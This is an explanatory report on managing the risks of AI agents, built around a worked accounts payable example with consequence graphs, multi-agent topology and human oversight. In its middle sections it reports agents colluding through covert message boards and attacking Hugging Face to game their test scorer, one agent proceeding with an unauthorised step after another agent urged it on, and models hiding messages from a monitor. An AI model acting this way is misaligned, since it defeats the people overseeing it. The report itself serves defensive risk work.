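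### The same task, several times

A horizon also doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. An agent that scores 50 per cent could succeed at the same half of the tasks every time, or it could have an even chance on each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* distinguishes these cases by running every task several times. A task's consistency is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed, and the agent's consistency score is the average over all tasks. The first agent would score 1 and the second about 0.

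The manufacturer would much rather have the consistent agent, because it could find out which invoices that agent gets wrong and send those to the clerk. The other agent could get any invoice wrong, so the manufacturer wouldn't know which ones to send.

According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. Its average on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5 to 92.5 per cent, because it could have answered each remaining question correctly up to four times out of five. If that average were 90 per cent, a buyer who saw only the average might not realise that the model got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

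*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also measures how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. It compares every success with every failure and calculates how often the success had the higher stated confidence. A result near 50 per cent means the stated confidence is useless for deciding which invoices the clerk should see.

### How reliable an agent needs to be

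Wallsten and Oh Lam summarise a filing in which Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs 99.9 to 99.999 per cent reliability, and contrasted this with what today's agents achieve. At 1,000 tasks a month, 99.9 per cent reliability allows one failure a month, while 99.999 per cent allows about one in eight years.

If an agent takes 100 independent steps and cannot recover from errors, 99.9 per cent reliability over the whole task requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps, and 99.999 per cent requires about one in ten million. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent meets the lower level, a firm needs about 3,000 test runs in a row without a failure. The higher level requires about 300,000. Almost nobody will run 300,000 realistic tests of an agent whose vendor changes the model several times a year. In practice, an operator that needs such reliability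 has to get most of it from fixed software around the agent.

The size of the loss from an agent's failure matters as much as the failure rate. One wrong payment a month may be tolerable for an accounts payable agent if the payments are small, but a similar failure rate may not be tolerable at a power station. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes the losses from agents as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. It recommends measuring the whole course of a task, because an agent can reach the right result after doing something dangerous on the way.

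An average can conceal a rare disaster. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* scores the harm of rule violations with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity, and averages them over the tasks in which a violation occurred. Nine trivial violations and one disaster average 0.325, compared with 0.25 for ten trivial violations. On this scale, a disaster counts only four times as much as a trivial violation, when the real ratio in dollars could be ten thousand. The manufacturer should list the worst outcomes separately and leave them out of any average.

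### The tool inventory

An agent can do harm only through its tools, so going through the tools one at a time is the easiest way to find the worst outcomes. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's draft, organisations keep an inventory that records the scope of each tool's consequences, whether they can be reversed, how the tool authenticates requests, and what new risk arises when the agent combines it with other tools. The manufacturer might fill it in as follows.

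| Tool | Consequence scope | Reversible? | Authentication | Risk in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox (read) | None by itself | Nothing to reverse | The agent's own login, but anyone can send mail in | With any tool that acts, an outsider's text can trigger an action |
| Purchase orders (read) | None by itself | Nothing to reverse | The agent's own login | With outgoing email, the firm's prices could leak |
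| Ledger (write) | The firm's accounts | Yes, with a correcting entry | The agent's own login | With payment, a wrong entry makes a wrong payment look right |
| Bank interface (pay) | Up to $20,000 per payment | Only if the recipient gives the money back | A pass that expires after the payment run | With the inbox, fraud by email |

The column on combinations is the most useful because two tools that look harmless alone can be dangerous together. It is also the hardest to complete. Four tools make six pairs, which a risk officer can review in an afternoon, but fifty tools make 1,225 pairs, and some risks arise only when three tools are combined.

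Reversibility is a matter of degree. An overpaid supplier who wants more business will usually return the money, but a fraudster won't. A firm can cancel some transfers only within a short window. Recording who has to cooperate in undoing an action and how long the firm has would help more than just labeling it reversible or irreversible.

### The consequence graph

The inventory describes each tool separately. The Alliance's draft also proposes a consequence graph, which connects an agent's possible actions to their results. NIST defines risk as a combination of likelihood and consequence, and the graph can represent both by assigning probabilities to its links and losses to the final results.

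The graph below covers one kind of failure, a misread amount. All its numbers are invented. In this example, the firm handles 1,000 invoices a month, each wrong payment is $5,000 too high, and the firm compares its ledger with the warehouse's delivery records every night.

| From | What happens next | Invented probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice arrives | The reader returns the wrong amount | 2% | The agent looks for a match |
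| Wrong amount | No purchase order fits | 75% | The invoice goes to the clerk, no loss |
| Wrong amount | The agent accepts a purchase order anyway | 25% | Wrong ledger entry, wrong payment |
| Wrong payment | The nightly comparison misses it | 20% | The firm loses $5,000 |
| Wrong payment | The nightly comparison finds it | 80% | The firm asks for its money back |
| Firm asks for its money back | The supplier returns it | 50% | No loss |
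| Firm asks for its money back | The supplier does not | 50% | The firm loses $5,000 |

The reader misreads 20 of 1,000 invoices, and 5 of those errors lead to a wrong payment. The nightly comparison misses one, which costs the firm $5,000. It finds the other four, but the firm recovers only two of those payments and loses the other two, which costs another $10,000. The expected loss is $15,000 a month.

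Now suppose the agent holds each day's payments until the nightly comparison finishes. The firm buys nothing new and only changes the order of two existing steps. The comparison still finds four of the five errors, but the money hasn't left yet, so the firm corrects the ledger and pays the right amount. Only the missed error causes a loss, and the expected loss falls to $5,000.

Holding the payments overnight helps because it allows time to check them. Without that check, the firm would lose the same money a day later. The delay would also have no benefit if suppliers always returned overpayments, because the payments would then be fully reversible.

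Alternatively, the manufacturer could keep the order unchanged and add a second, independent reading of each invoice. If that costs $200 a month and catches 90 per cent of misreadings, the expected loss from wrong payments falls to a tenth of what it was.

| Arrangement | Wrong payments per 1,000 invoices | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays at once | 5 | $15,000 |
| Payment waits for the nightly comparison | 1 | $5,000 |
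| Second reading, agent pays at once | 0.5 | $1,700 |
| Second reading, and payment waits | 0.1 | $700 |

The second reading looks like better value, but only if it is independent of the first. If the manufacturer used the same model twice and the second pass caught only half the misreadings, the cost would be $7,700, and waiting for the comparison would be the better choice. The comparison with delivery records is valuable partly because it uses evidence that the invoice reader did not process. A person's approval before payment is another possible check and would go in the same place in the graph.

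### Testing under degraded conditions

The probabilities in the graph apply to ordinary conditions, but the Berkeley profile also calls for tests in bad conditions. The manufacturer could use its test ledger and dummy bank to create all four kinds of disturbance that PPC Land reports.

| Condition | A test for the payables agent | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Partial system failure | The bank interface accepts a payment but sends no confirmation | The agent pays twice |
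| Limited resources | The budget for model calls runs out halfway through the invoices | The agent skips the supplier check to save calls |
| Deadline | Two hundred invoices fall due in an hour | The agent accepts poorer matches |
| Sudden change | The clerk cancels a purchase order during the run | The agent pays from the copy it read earlier |

These tests deserve more weight than the rarity of the conditions suggests. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 per cent of payments wrong when the invoice reader is available. The reader is unavailable for 2 per cent of invoices, and the main agent then guesses and gets 20 per cent of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.89 per cent, and nearly half of the wrong payments come from that 2 per cent of invoices. An evaluation run only while the reader was available would miss those errors.

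The tests cannot show how often the bad conditions will occur, so the manufacturer needs to estimate this from its own records of outages and month-end rushes, or make a deliberately pessimistic guess. The tests also cover only the disturbances that somebody thought of.

The Berkeley group pairs this testing with checks after deployment. PPC Land reports that the group recommends comparing an agent's current performance with its past performance, and detecting failures in real time where an agent takes high-stakes actions that nobody can reverse. For such actions, detection is of little use unless it comes before the action. If an alert comes one second after the transfer, the manufacturer still has to ask the supplier to return the money.

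### Unknown probabilities

The graph depends on probabilities that nobody knows. The figures above are invented, and a manufacturer with a new agent would have little better. Multiplying several guesses produces a number that looks precise but may be wrong by a factor of ten. A manager who sees "$5,000" in a report will probably forget that it rests on guesses.

But many decisions don't require the exact number. In the example, holding payments until after the comparison cuts the loss to a third whether the reader gets 2 per cent of invoices wrong or 0.2 per cent, and whatever the average overpayment is, because those figures scale the loss equally with and without the hold. Only the chance that the comparison finds an error and the chance that the supplier repays an overpayment affect the ratio. As long as a day's delay costs nothing, waiting cannot increase the loss, whatever the probabilities.

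The choice between the second reading and the delay depends mainly on what share of misreadings the second reading catches. With the other figures as given, the second reading is cheaper if it catches more than 68 per cent. The manufacturer can measure that share in a week by running both readers over last year's invoices, for which it already knows the correct amounts. In general, a good way to use a graph of guesses is to find the guess that the decision depends on most and measure it.

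The firm will not be able to estimate some probabilities, especially for attacks. An attacker who finds a weakness will use it again, so a past frequency of zero means very little. For those branches, the firm should set a hard limit on the size of the loss, such as the $20,000 cap on a single payment and a cap on the daily total.

### Too many paths

An agent chooses its own steps, so the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten tools and twenty steps there are 10^20 sequences, too many for any firm to list. The graph above contains one failure that somebody had already seen.

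A firm can take each irreversible action in the tool inventory and work backwards to what must happen before it, without listing the routes. The payables agent has one such action, and every route to it passes through the bank interface. A check in that interface, such as the limit for each supplier, therefore applies even to routes that nobody has thought of. Finding the steps that every route must pass through is probably the best use of the graph, and it does not require probabilities.

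This works less well for agents with very general tools. An agent that can run any command on a server can take thousands of irreversible actions, all covered by a single entry in the inventory. Few people would have predicted that the credential mismatch at PocketOS would lead to deleted backups. Working backwards from "someone deletes the backups" could still have helped, because the first question would have been which credentials allow it. If a firm can't find a narrow point before an irreversible action, it should create one or keep the tool away from the agent.

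Missing branches matter most after a firm has reduced the losses from the branches it knows about. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, gets through and costs $20,000. That adds $2,000 a month, which is small compared with an expected loss of $15,000 but nearly three times the $700 that remains in the best arrangement. The manufacturer could fairly tell its board that misread amounts cost $700 a month, but not that this is the total cost of the agent's errors.

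A graph without numbers still shows which actions the firm cannot undo, which checks come before them and which come too late, and whether any route avoids every check. A small firm could draw one in a day and would probably find something to change. But the graph doesn't show how much to spend on a check or whether the remaining risk is within the firm's tolerance. To work those out, the manufacturer needs at least rough figures for how often its agent is wrong and how much of the money comes back.

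## Interaction between agents

The payables agent exchanges data with two sub-agents all day, and some suppliers may soon use their own agents to send invoices and chase late payments. The payables agent's loss estimates did not account for these interactions. The group can fail even if every agent passes its own tests.

Suppose the invoice reader writes dates with the day first, so that 5 April becomes 05/04, and the main agent reads them with the month first. The main agent schedules the payment for 4 May and the supplier charges a late fee. A tester who compared the reader's dates with the scans would have found no fault, and neither would a tester who gave the main agent dates in the format it expects.

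Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, produced the same kind of failure with simulated driving. They trained one language model on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Either rule works well when everyone follows it, but the specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The sample is small and the models, versions of GPT-3.5, are old, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

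### Miscoordination, conflict, collusion and contagion

Hammond and colleagues classify group failures by the agents' aims and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an aim but fail to act together, as in the date mix-up. It is most likely where one principal deploys several agents on a joint task, as the manufacturer does. Hammond and colleagues expect it to become rarer as models get better at communicating, except where decisions must be made in a split second or communication costs too much. The manufacturer can avoid the date mix-up now by requiring a single date format.

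Conflict occurs when agents with different aims reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Suppose the manufacturer disputes a tenth of a delivery. Its agent withholds the whole payment, and the supplier's agent stops all shipments. Both firms would have preferred that the manufacturer pay for the undisputed nine tenths while they argued about the rest. Each agent was already serving its principal faithfully, so making either one more faithful would not help.

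More capable models may still fail to cooperate. In a negotiation, neither side knows the least the other would accept, and each has a reason to hide its own limit. Both therefore ask for more than they need, and sometimes they fail to agree. Agents that share a resource face a similar problem. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed fishing grounds, pastures and pollution in groups. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. Newer models might do better, but they would still have an incentive to take a little more than their share.

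Collusion is cooperation that someone has good reason not to want. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and a study that Hammond and colleagues cite found that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two rivals and by 9 per cent across markets with any competition. The evidence is indirect because it comes from prices, not the programs themselves, but it suggests that the algorithms learned not to undercut each other, which they could do without any station owner intending it.

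Collusion can also happen inside one firm. The supplier checker is useful only if it sometimes disagrees with the main agent. If it learned to approve whatever the main agent proposed, the two would be colluding, and the firm would see only successful checks.

Contagion is the passing of a false statement or planted instruction from one agent to another, whatever their goals. Hammond and colleagues separate such failures from the other three because they come from agents' mistakes and weaknesses rather than the competent pursuit of a goal. The misread $18,500 spread this way from the invoice reader to the main agent to the ledger, and would have reached any other agent that used the ledger.

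Planted instructions are worse because they can make the receiving agent pass them on. According to PPC Land, the Berkeley group compares them to computer worms that change form as they spread. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which 94.4 per cent of agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and all were vulnerable to attacks that exploit trust between agents. These figures measure how many agents were vulnerable, not how often attacks succeed, but they give companies no reason to trust a message more because it came from another agent.

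Real cases don't always fit one category. Two simple pricing programs on Amazon once drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by reacting to each other's prices. Hammond and colleagues mention this alongside collusion, but it looks more like conflict because it is hard to see which seller gained. The category affects the choice of remedy, since better communication fixes most miscoordination but makes collusion worse.

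### Topology analysis

The Cloud Security Alliance's draft proposes a topology analysis, which maps the agents in a system. The map shows which agents can send input to which others, where trust changes, and how a compromise of one agent would spread.

| Sender | Receiver | What passes | Does trust change? | What a compromised sender could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's agent, or anyone with email | Main agent | Invoices, reminders, questions | Yes, the text comes from outside the firm | Put false claims or planted instructions in front of the agent that pays |
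| Main agent | Invoice reader | One scanned invoice | No, though the scan itself came from outside | Choose which scans the reader sees |
| Invoice reader | Main agent | Amount, date, invoice number | Yes, because the reader has just processed a stranger's document | Cause a wrong ledger entry and a wrong payment |
| Supplier checker | Main agent | Whether the details match | No, it reads only the firm's own records | Approve details that don't match |
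| Main agent | Bank interface | Payment requests | Yes, the request leaves the firm | Pay up to $20,000 at a time to approved suppliers |
| Main agent | Supplier's agent | Answers about payments | Yes, the text leaves the firm | Leak prices, or pass a planted instruction to suppliers |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. The invoice reader's answers come from documents that strangers wrote, so the main agent should treat them as untrusted, however narrow the reader's own permissions are. A manager would naturally place the reader inside the trusted area because it belongs to the manufacturer.

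The map must also include places where one agent can write something that another will read, even if the agents never exchange a message. For example, the main agent might write a comment beside each ledger entry, copying a phrase or two from the invoice, and another agent might read those comments at the end of the month to write a report. A sentence that an attacker put in an invoice can then reach the reporting agent through the ledger, even though nobody set up a channel between the two agents.

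The last row determines whether the manufacturer passes a compromise on to others. If a compromised agent writes to m other agents, and a fraction a of them adopt the instruction and pass it on, the result is m × a new compromised agents on average. The spread grows when that number is above 1. With 200 suppliers' agents and a fraction of only 1 per cent, each compromised agent produces two more, so an attack that starts with one agent adds 32 in the fifth round. Real networks overlap, so growth would slow as the instruction reached agents that already had it.

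The share may also vary widely. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar systems as a risk of networks. If most suppliers build on the same underlying model, wording that deceives one of their agents will probably deceive many. The manufacturer can't do much about that, but it can write its agent's replies to suppliers from fixed templates. The replies then can't carry a planted sentence, so the chain ends at the manufacturer even if its own agent is deceived.

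A topology analysis shows which routes are possible but not how likely anyone is to use them. It also goes out of date as soon as an agent creates new sub-agents or a supplier connects a new system. This is a smaller problem for the manufacturer, whose map has few lines and could be redrawn in an hour, than for a firm whose agents create others as they work.

### Testing and separating a group

According to PPC Land, the Berkeley profile recommends that evaluators prioritize the complex, multi-stage effects of interaction over tests on single agents, because an agent that testers judge safe in isolation may still contribute to harmful outcomes among other agents.

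"Extending NIST AI Risk Management Profiles to Agentic AI" recommends comparing a team of agents with single agents doing parts of the same task, which can separate faults in how the agents interact from their individual errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reader agent gets 98 per cent of invoices right when tested alone, the checker 99.5 per cent, and the main agent 99 per cent when its inputs are correct. If their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the team should get 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.99, or about 96.5 per cent, right, which leaves about 35 wrong invoices in 1,000. If the team gets 70 wrong, about half come from the way the agents work together, and improving any one agent won't remove those. If it gets only 15 wrong, the agents are catching each other's mistakes. A trial of 100 invoices would be too small to tell, since chance could move the result by several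 percentage points.

This comparison finds accidents. To find attacks, testers can red-team the group, and they need to follow each attack through every agent. For the manufacturer, a tester could play the supplier's agent, behave normally for thirty messages, and then mention that the clerk approved a higher price last week. The tester would watch whether the main agent repeats the claim to the supplier checker, whether the claim comes back looking like a confirmed fact, and whether a payment follows. Testing the main agent alone with one suspicious email would miss this.

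The Berkeley group also advises limiting what agents can share, partly to prevent covert channels. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one model hid a message for another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched for it. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 18 per cent, and the much older GPT-2 never did. Nobody had trained the models to do this. The success rate rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

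The manufacturer's agents don't need free text. If the invoice reader may return only an amount, a date and an invoice number, its output has very little room for a hidden message or a planted instruction. But the reader then can't report anything unusual, such as a second page that seems to have been altered. A short list of fixed codes, such as "unreadable" or "possible alteration", restores most of that ability.

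According to PPC Land, the group also warns that agents rewarded only for outdoing their peers may learn to sabotage them or misuse resources. The warning applies mainly to companies that train agents, but a firm can make a similar mistake when it scores them. If the manufacturer kept whichever of two invoice readers had more figures accepted, it would favour a reader that never reported a scan as unreadable.

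Rewarding agents for agreeing is dangerous too, and the advice, as reported, doesn't address it. Hammond and colleagues point out that many methods for making AI safe depend on agents not cooperating, for example when one model checks another. A supplier checker that gains from agreement will agree. The manufacturer should score both agents against the correct state of the accounts, which rewards neither rivalry nor agreement.

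Finally, the Berkeley group recommends separate channels that isolate agents' traffic from other digital traffic, to keep malware and other failures from spreading. If a manufacturer required suppliers' agents to use a dedicated address, it could close that address during an attack while its staff kept emailing suppliers. A separate channel would not stop agents from sending false information.

### The Hugging Face incident

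OpenAI's tests in July 2026 challenged all of this advice. The company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and it had launched tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks, intending each to work alone. But some agents found they could leave messages for one another through an internal service they all used to install software.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the resulting message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

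Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An agent that could hand back a task it could not solve would have had less reason to look for help. Likewise, an agent processing invoices would have less reason to look for help if it could hand back an invoice that matches nothing.

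METR concludes that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would teach the others something. It also finds that one agent became an organiser. Of 30 agents that investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

These findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reports that the company redacted nothing further that mattered to the conclusions. The broad numbers are probably sound because they rest on a copy of the messages themselves, but the classification of messages by topic is less certain.

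In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the incident was mainly collusion, because the agents cooperated when their operator did not want them to. It also involved contagion. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. There was some miscoordination too, as agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some agents declined to take part.

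Interaction alone does not explain why these agents behaved dangerously. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had increasingly rewarded cheating and probing beyond the set limits, so careful testing of single agents might have revealed the tendency. The agent that hesitated and then obeyed is a better example of a group making its members' behavior worse.

A rare act also becomes likely when there are many agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would think of leaving a note for the others. A trial with 1,000 agents would miss this about 90 per cent of the time, but among 20,000 agents the chance that at least one does it is about 86 per cent. Once the note exists, the other agents don't have to think of the idea themselves.

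#### Which controls would have mattered

A topology analysis is the most directly relevant to the incident, provided that it covers shared services. In May, agents had built an earlier message board using credentials that OpenAI had issued to all of them. They didn't need to exploit any vulnerability to do so, according to OpenAI's August technical report. A diagram of where one agent could write and another could read would have connected all of these agents through a single service, while a diagram of intended messages would have shown no connections between them.

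After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board. Agents had a new board by 8 July because the service still let them notice traces of each other's activity. OpenAI now argues for several independent, overlapping controls, on the assumption that any one of them may fail.

The Berkeley advice to keep agents' traffic separate from other traffic might have protected Hugging Face, since the attack had to cross the internet to get there, but it would not have stopped the agents from talking to each other. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to isolate the agents from one another. More isolated environments are among the changes it has announced.

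Limits on sharing depend on someone policing the channel, and the agents' channel was never an official one. Similarly, an evaluator who believes that agents are working separately would not think to test them as a group. But OpenAI trains models to collaborate through an approved tool, and it believes the improvised messaging grew out of that training. A developer that trains agents to cooperate should therefore also test what large numbers of them do when it has switched cooperation off. The advice about rewards for beating peers did not apply, because the agents were helping each other.

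OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning but left it off for these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though such an estimate is easier to make after studying the incident. The company also plans to train its models to distrust instructions from agents that lack the authority to give them, which targets contagion more directly than any network control.

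### Agents of several organisations

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion on 20 July. Until then, Hugging Face could see the attack, while OpenAI held the records of the agents that had carried it out. Knowledge was also scattered within OpenAI. One team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance.

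This is a serious difficulty for any profile, because the AI RMF and the documents built on it address one organisation at a time, and that organisation maps its own systems. The manufacturer's topology analysis stops at the supplier's agent. If that agent also takes messages from a shipping company's agent, and the shipping company's inbox is open to anyone, then a stranger has a route to the manufacturer's bank account that no organisation has mapped. NIST's category for third-party risk, Manage 3, helps only a little, because its subcategories deal with resources and models that an organisation uses. The manufacturer didn't choose its supplier's agent and has no right to inspect it.

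If every firm treats everything from outside as untrusted, they can guard well against contagion without anyone having the whole map. A bank interface that refuses unknown accounts will refuse them however many agents the request passed through. This approach works badly against collusion, because the warning signs may not exist inside any one firm. Each German petrol station could have examined its own algorithm and found that it set prices sensibly in response to its rivals. Only someone who compared prices and margins across many stations could see the pattern.

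Standards could address some of the risks that arise when agents interact. On the page for its AI Agent Standards Initiative, NIST (2026) describes security evaluations that would inform protocols and let buyers compare products. The initiative's work on identity could also let a manufacturer confirm that a message comes from its supplier's agent. It could not show whether a planted instruction had deceived that agent, since a deceived agent still has valid credentials.

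Identifying agents is more useful after something has gone wrong. PPC Land reports that the Berkeley group suggests identifiers that trace an agent's dealings with several parties and tie it to a real company or person. The group also wants organisations to report incidents to public databases. If many firms did both, an investigator could piece together the path of an incident even if no firm had seen all of it. But few firms will report an embarrassing incident unless a regulator or an insurer asks them to.

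Hammond and colleagues look beyond the single firm, calling for tests of how models behave with one another, secure protocols for agents that need to trust each other, and work on who is liable when no single system caused the harm. They also suggest learning from the regulation of financial markets, where authorities already oversee many automated traders. Most of these are research directions that a risk officer can't adopt this year.

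The manufacturer can still extend its map by one step through its contracts. It could require a supplier to disclose who can send messages to its agent, name a person who can switch the agent off, and give notice within a day if someone compromises the agent. A large supplier may refuse, in which case the manufacturer can keep accepting that supplier's invoices through a form with fixed fields and not let the two agents exchange messages.

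## Human oversight of long-running tasks

Many of the controls described so far, such as the limit on payments to each supplier, end with a person making a decision. How well this works depends on what the person sees, how early they see it, and how many other requests are waiting.

| Form of oversight | What the person does | With the payables agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Authorises every action before the agent takes it | The clerk confirms every transfer | It is slow, and the clerk may stop reading |
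| Supervision with power to intervene | Watches while the agent works, and can stop or redirect it | The clerk sees payments as they go out and can pause the run | The clerk has to notice the problem in time |
| Review afterwards | Examines finished work, or a sample of it | The clerk checks yesterday's payments | It comes too late for anything the firm cannot undo |

A human who approves each action is often described as "in the loop", and one who supervises is described as "on the loop". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them. It recommends choosing a mix of oversight based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For the manufacturer, that would mean reviewing ledger entries afterwards, since a correcting entry can fix errors, and approving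 at least some bank transfers beforehand.

### Checkpoints and layers in the Berkeley profile

The Berkeley group's guidance under Map 3.5, NIST's subcategory on human oversight, relies on checkpoints at which a person reviews an agent's work. According to the Stanford Law School post, the quantitative triggers for a checkpoint are thresholds for how long the agent has worked unsupervised and how many API calls (requests to other software) it has made. The qualitative trigger is a request outside the agent's predefined scope.

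The manufacturer could set a checkpoint after two hours or 500 calls. If each invoice takes about ten calls, the clerk would review about 50 invoices at each call checkpoint. The time threshold is less useful because two hours could cover three invoices on a quiet day and several hundred at the end of the month. A checkpoint after every $50,000 in payments would address the firm's concern more directly.

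PPC Land reports that the group also recommends three layers of oversight. Automated monitoring covers routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical issues. At the manufacturer, software would check every payment, the clerk would review the ones it flags, and the head of finance and an auditor could serve as the committee. The committee would be too slow to approve individual transfers, but it could decide whether the agent should continue paying a supplier whose invoices the agent repeatedly misreads.

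People see only what the first layer sends them. The $18,500 payment passed every check on the agent's permissions, so a simple monitor would have classified it as routine.

### The objection that checkpoints look back

The Stanford post's author thinks checkpoints come too late. The argument has four premises:

1. A checkpoint assumes that an agent acts, pauses and waits for a person.
2. Real agents plan, call tools, delegate and revise their work within one continuous run, with no natural place to pause.
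3. A threshold triggers a review only after the agent has used up the time or made the calls.
4. By then the agent has already made the decisions that matter.

The author concludes that checkpoints are retrospective and that firms need approval gates, which block specified actions until a person authorises them.

The second premise misdescribes the software. A run may look continuous to the user, but the model sends each tool call as a separate request, and the surrounding software can hold any of them, which is how an approval gate works. If agents had no discrete steps, gates would fail for the same reason as checkpoints.

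The third and fourth premises are right about thresholds based on time or calls. If the agent misreads the first invoice after a checkpoint, it pays the invoice within about ten calls, and the clerk finds out some 490 calls later. The two premises don't apply to the qualitative trigger, as long as the software holds an out-of-scope request until someone answers it.

Gates have a similar weakness. By the time the agent submits the $18,500 payment for approval, the ledger already contains the misread figure, so the clerk will probably approve it. Because the gate comes after the decisions that led to the payment, it needs to show the clerk the original scan as well as the agent's summary.

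Checkpoints are also better than gates at revealing patterns. If a supplier redesigns its invoices and the agent starts paying the wrong amounts, someone who reviews 50 payments together is more likely to notice that all the odd ones come from the same supplier than a clerk who approves them one at a time over three days. Gates also cover only the actions that someone listed in advance.

The objection is weakest as a criticism of the whole profile, because PPC Land reports other measures that take effect earlier.

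| Measure | When it takes effect | With the payables agent |
|---|---|---|
| Validation of the agent's plan | Before the run starts | The clerk sees that the agent plans to pay 212 invoices, three of them from new suppliers |
| Mandatory review of high-risk or anomalous actions | Before the action, if the software holds it | The clerk checks a payment far above the supplier's usual range |
| Approval of external communications | Before the message leaves | The clerk reads a letter disputing a bill |
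| Checkpoint on time or calls | After the actions since the last checkpoint | The clerk reviews the last 50 payments |

The description of mandatory review does not specify that the agent must wait for the reviewer. A firm adopting the measure should add that requirement, because a review that starts when the transfer leaves is only a fast checkpoint and cannot prevent the transfer.

There is some evidence that people take plans more seriously than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission to act. Users may have rejected some of those plans only because they preferred another approach. Reviewing a plan also cannot catch errors the agent makes later, and the misread figure would appear only after the clerk had approved the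 month's run. The manufacturer therefore needs a gate at the bank as well.

The "rule of 2" helps to decide where gates are essential. In the version used by Spain's data protection authority, an agent without human oversight should not combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects individuals (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). Meta's version covers any action that changes something outside the agent. The payables agent reads strangers' email, sees suppliers' bank details and moves money, so under Meta's version it needs a person at some point in that chain.

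### How many reviewers

The number of reviewers a firm needs equals the number of agents times the actions each takes per hour, times the share of those actions that a person reviews, times the minutes per review, divided by 60.

Suppose a company runs 40 agents that each take 200 actions an hour, and 2 per cent of those actions go to a person for three minutes each. That makes 8,000 actions and 160 reviews an hour, or 480 minutes of work. The company needs eight people reviewing without a break, or eleven if each can spend only three quarters of their time on reviews. If the agents run day and night, it needs about 34 people on 40-hour weeks to keep even eight reviewing at all times. Approving every action would take 400 reviewers at a time.

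A company that assigns two people to the job instead of eight has in effect decided that each review will last 45 seconds.

People who review an automated monitor's alarms would spend most of their time on false ones. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of an agent's actions are harmful, and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 2 per cent of harmless actions. Of 8,000 actions, 8 are harmful, and the monitor flags about 7 of them along with about 160 harmless ones. Only about 4 per cent of the alarms are real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right about 96 per cent of the time.

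| Monitor | Real alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 2% of harmless actions | 7.2 | 160 | 4% | 8.4 |
| Catches 99%, flags 2% of harmless actions | 7.9 | 160 | 5% | 8.4 |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.4% of harmless actions | 7.2 | 32 | 18% | 2.0 |

Reducing false alarms greatly reduces the reviewers' workload because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones, while catching more harmful actions barely changes it. But a monitor tuned to raise fewer false alarms usually misses more harmful actions. Even the monitor in the first row misses 0.8 harmful actions an hour, or about 19 a day, and no reviewer sees those.

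The manufacturer's numbers are much smaller. With 1,000 payments a month and three minutes for each, approving every payment would take 50 hours, about a third of one clerk's time. The firm could afford that. But only about five payments would be wrong, so the clerk would review roughly 200 correct ones for each wrong one.

### Reviewers under load

Software companies provide the best evidence on what happens when reviewers get more work than they can handle. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague traditionally reads before the changes are merged into the main code. This approval gate existed long before AI agents.

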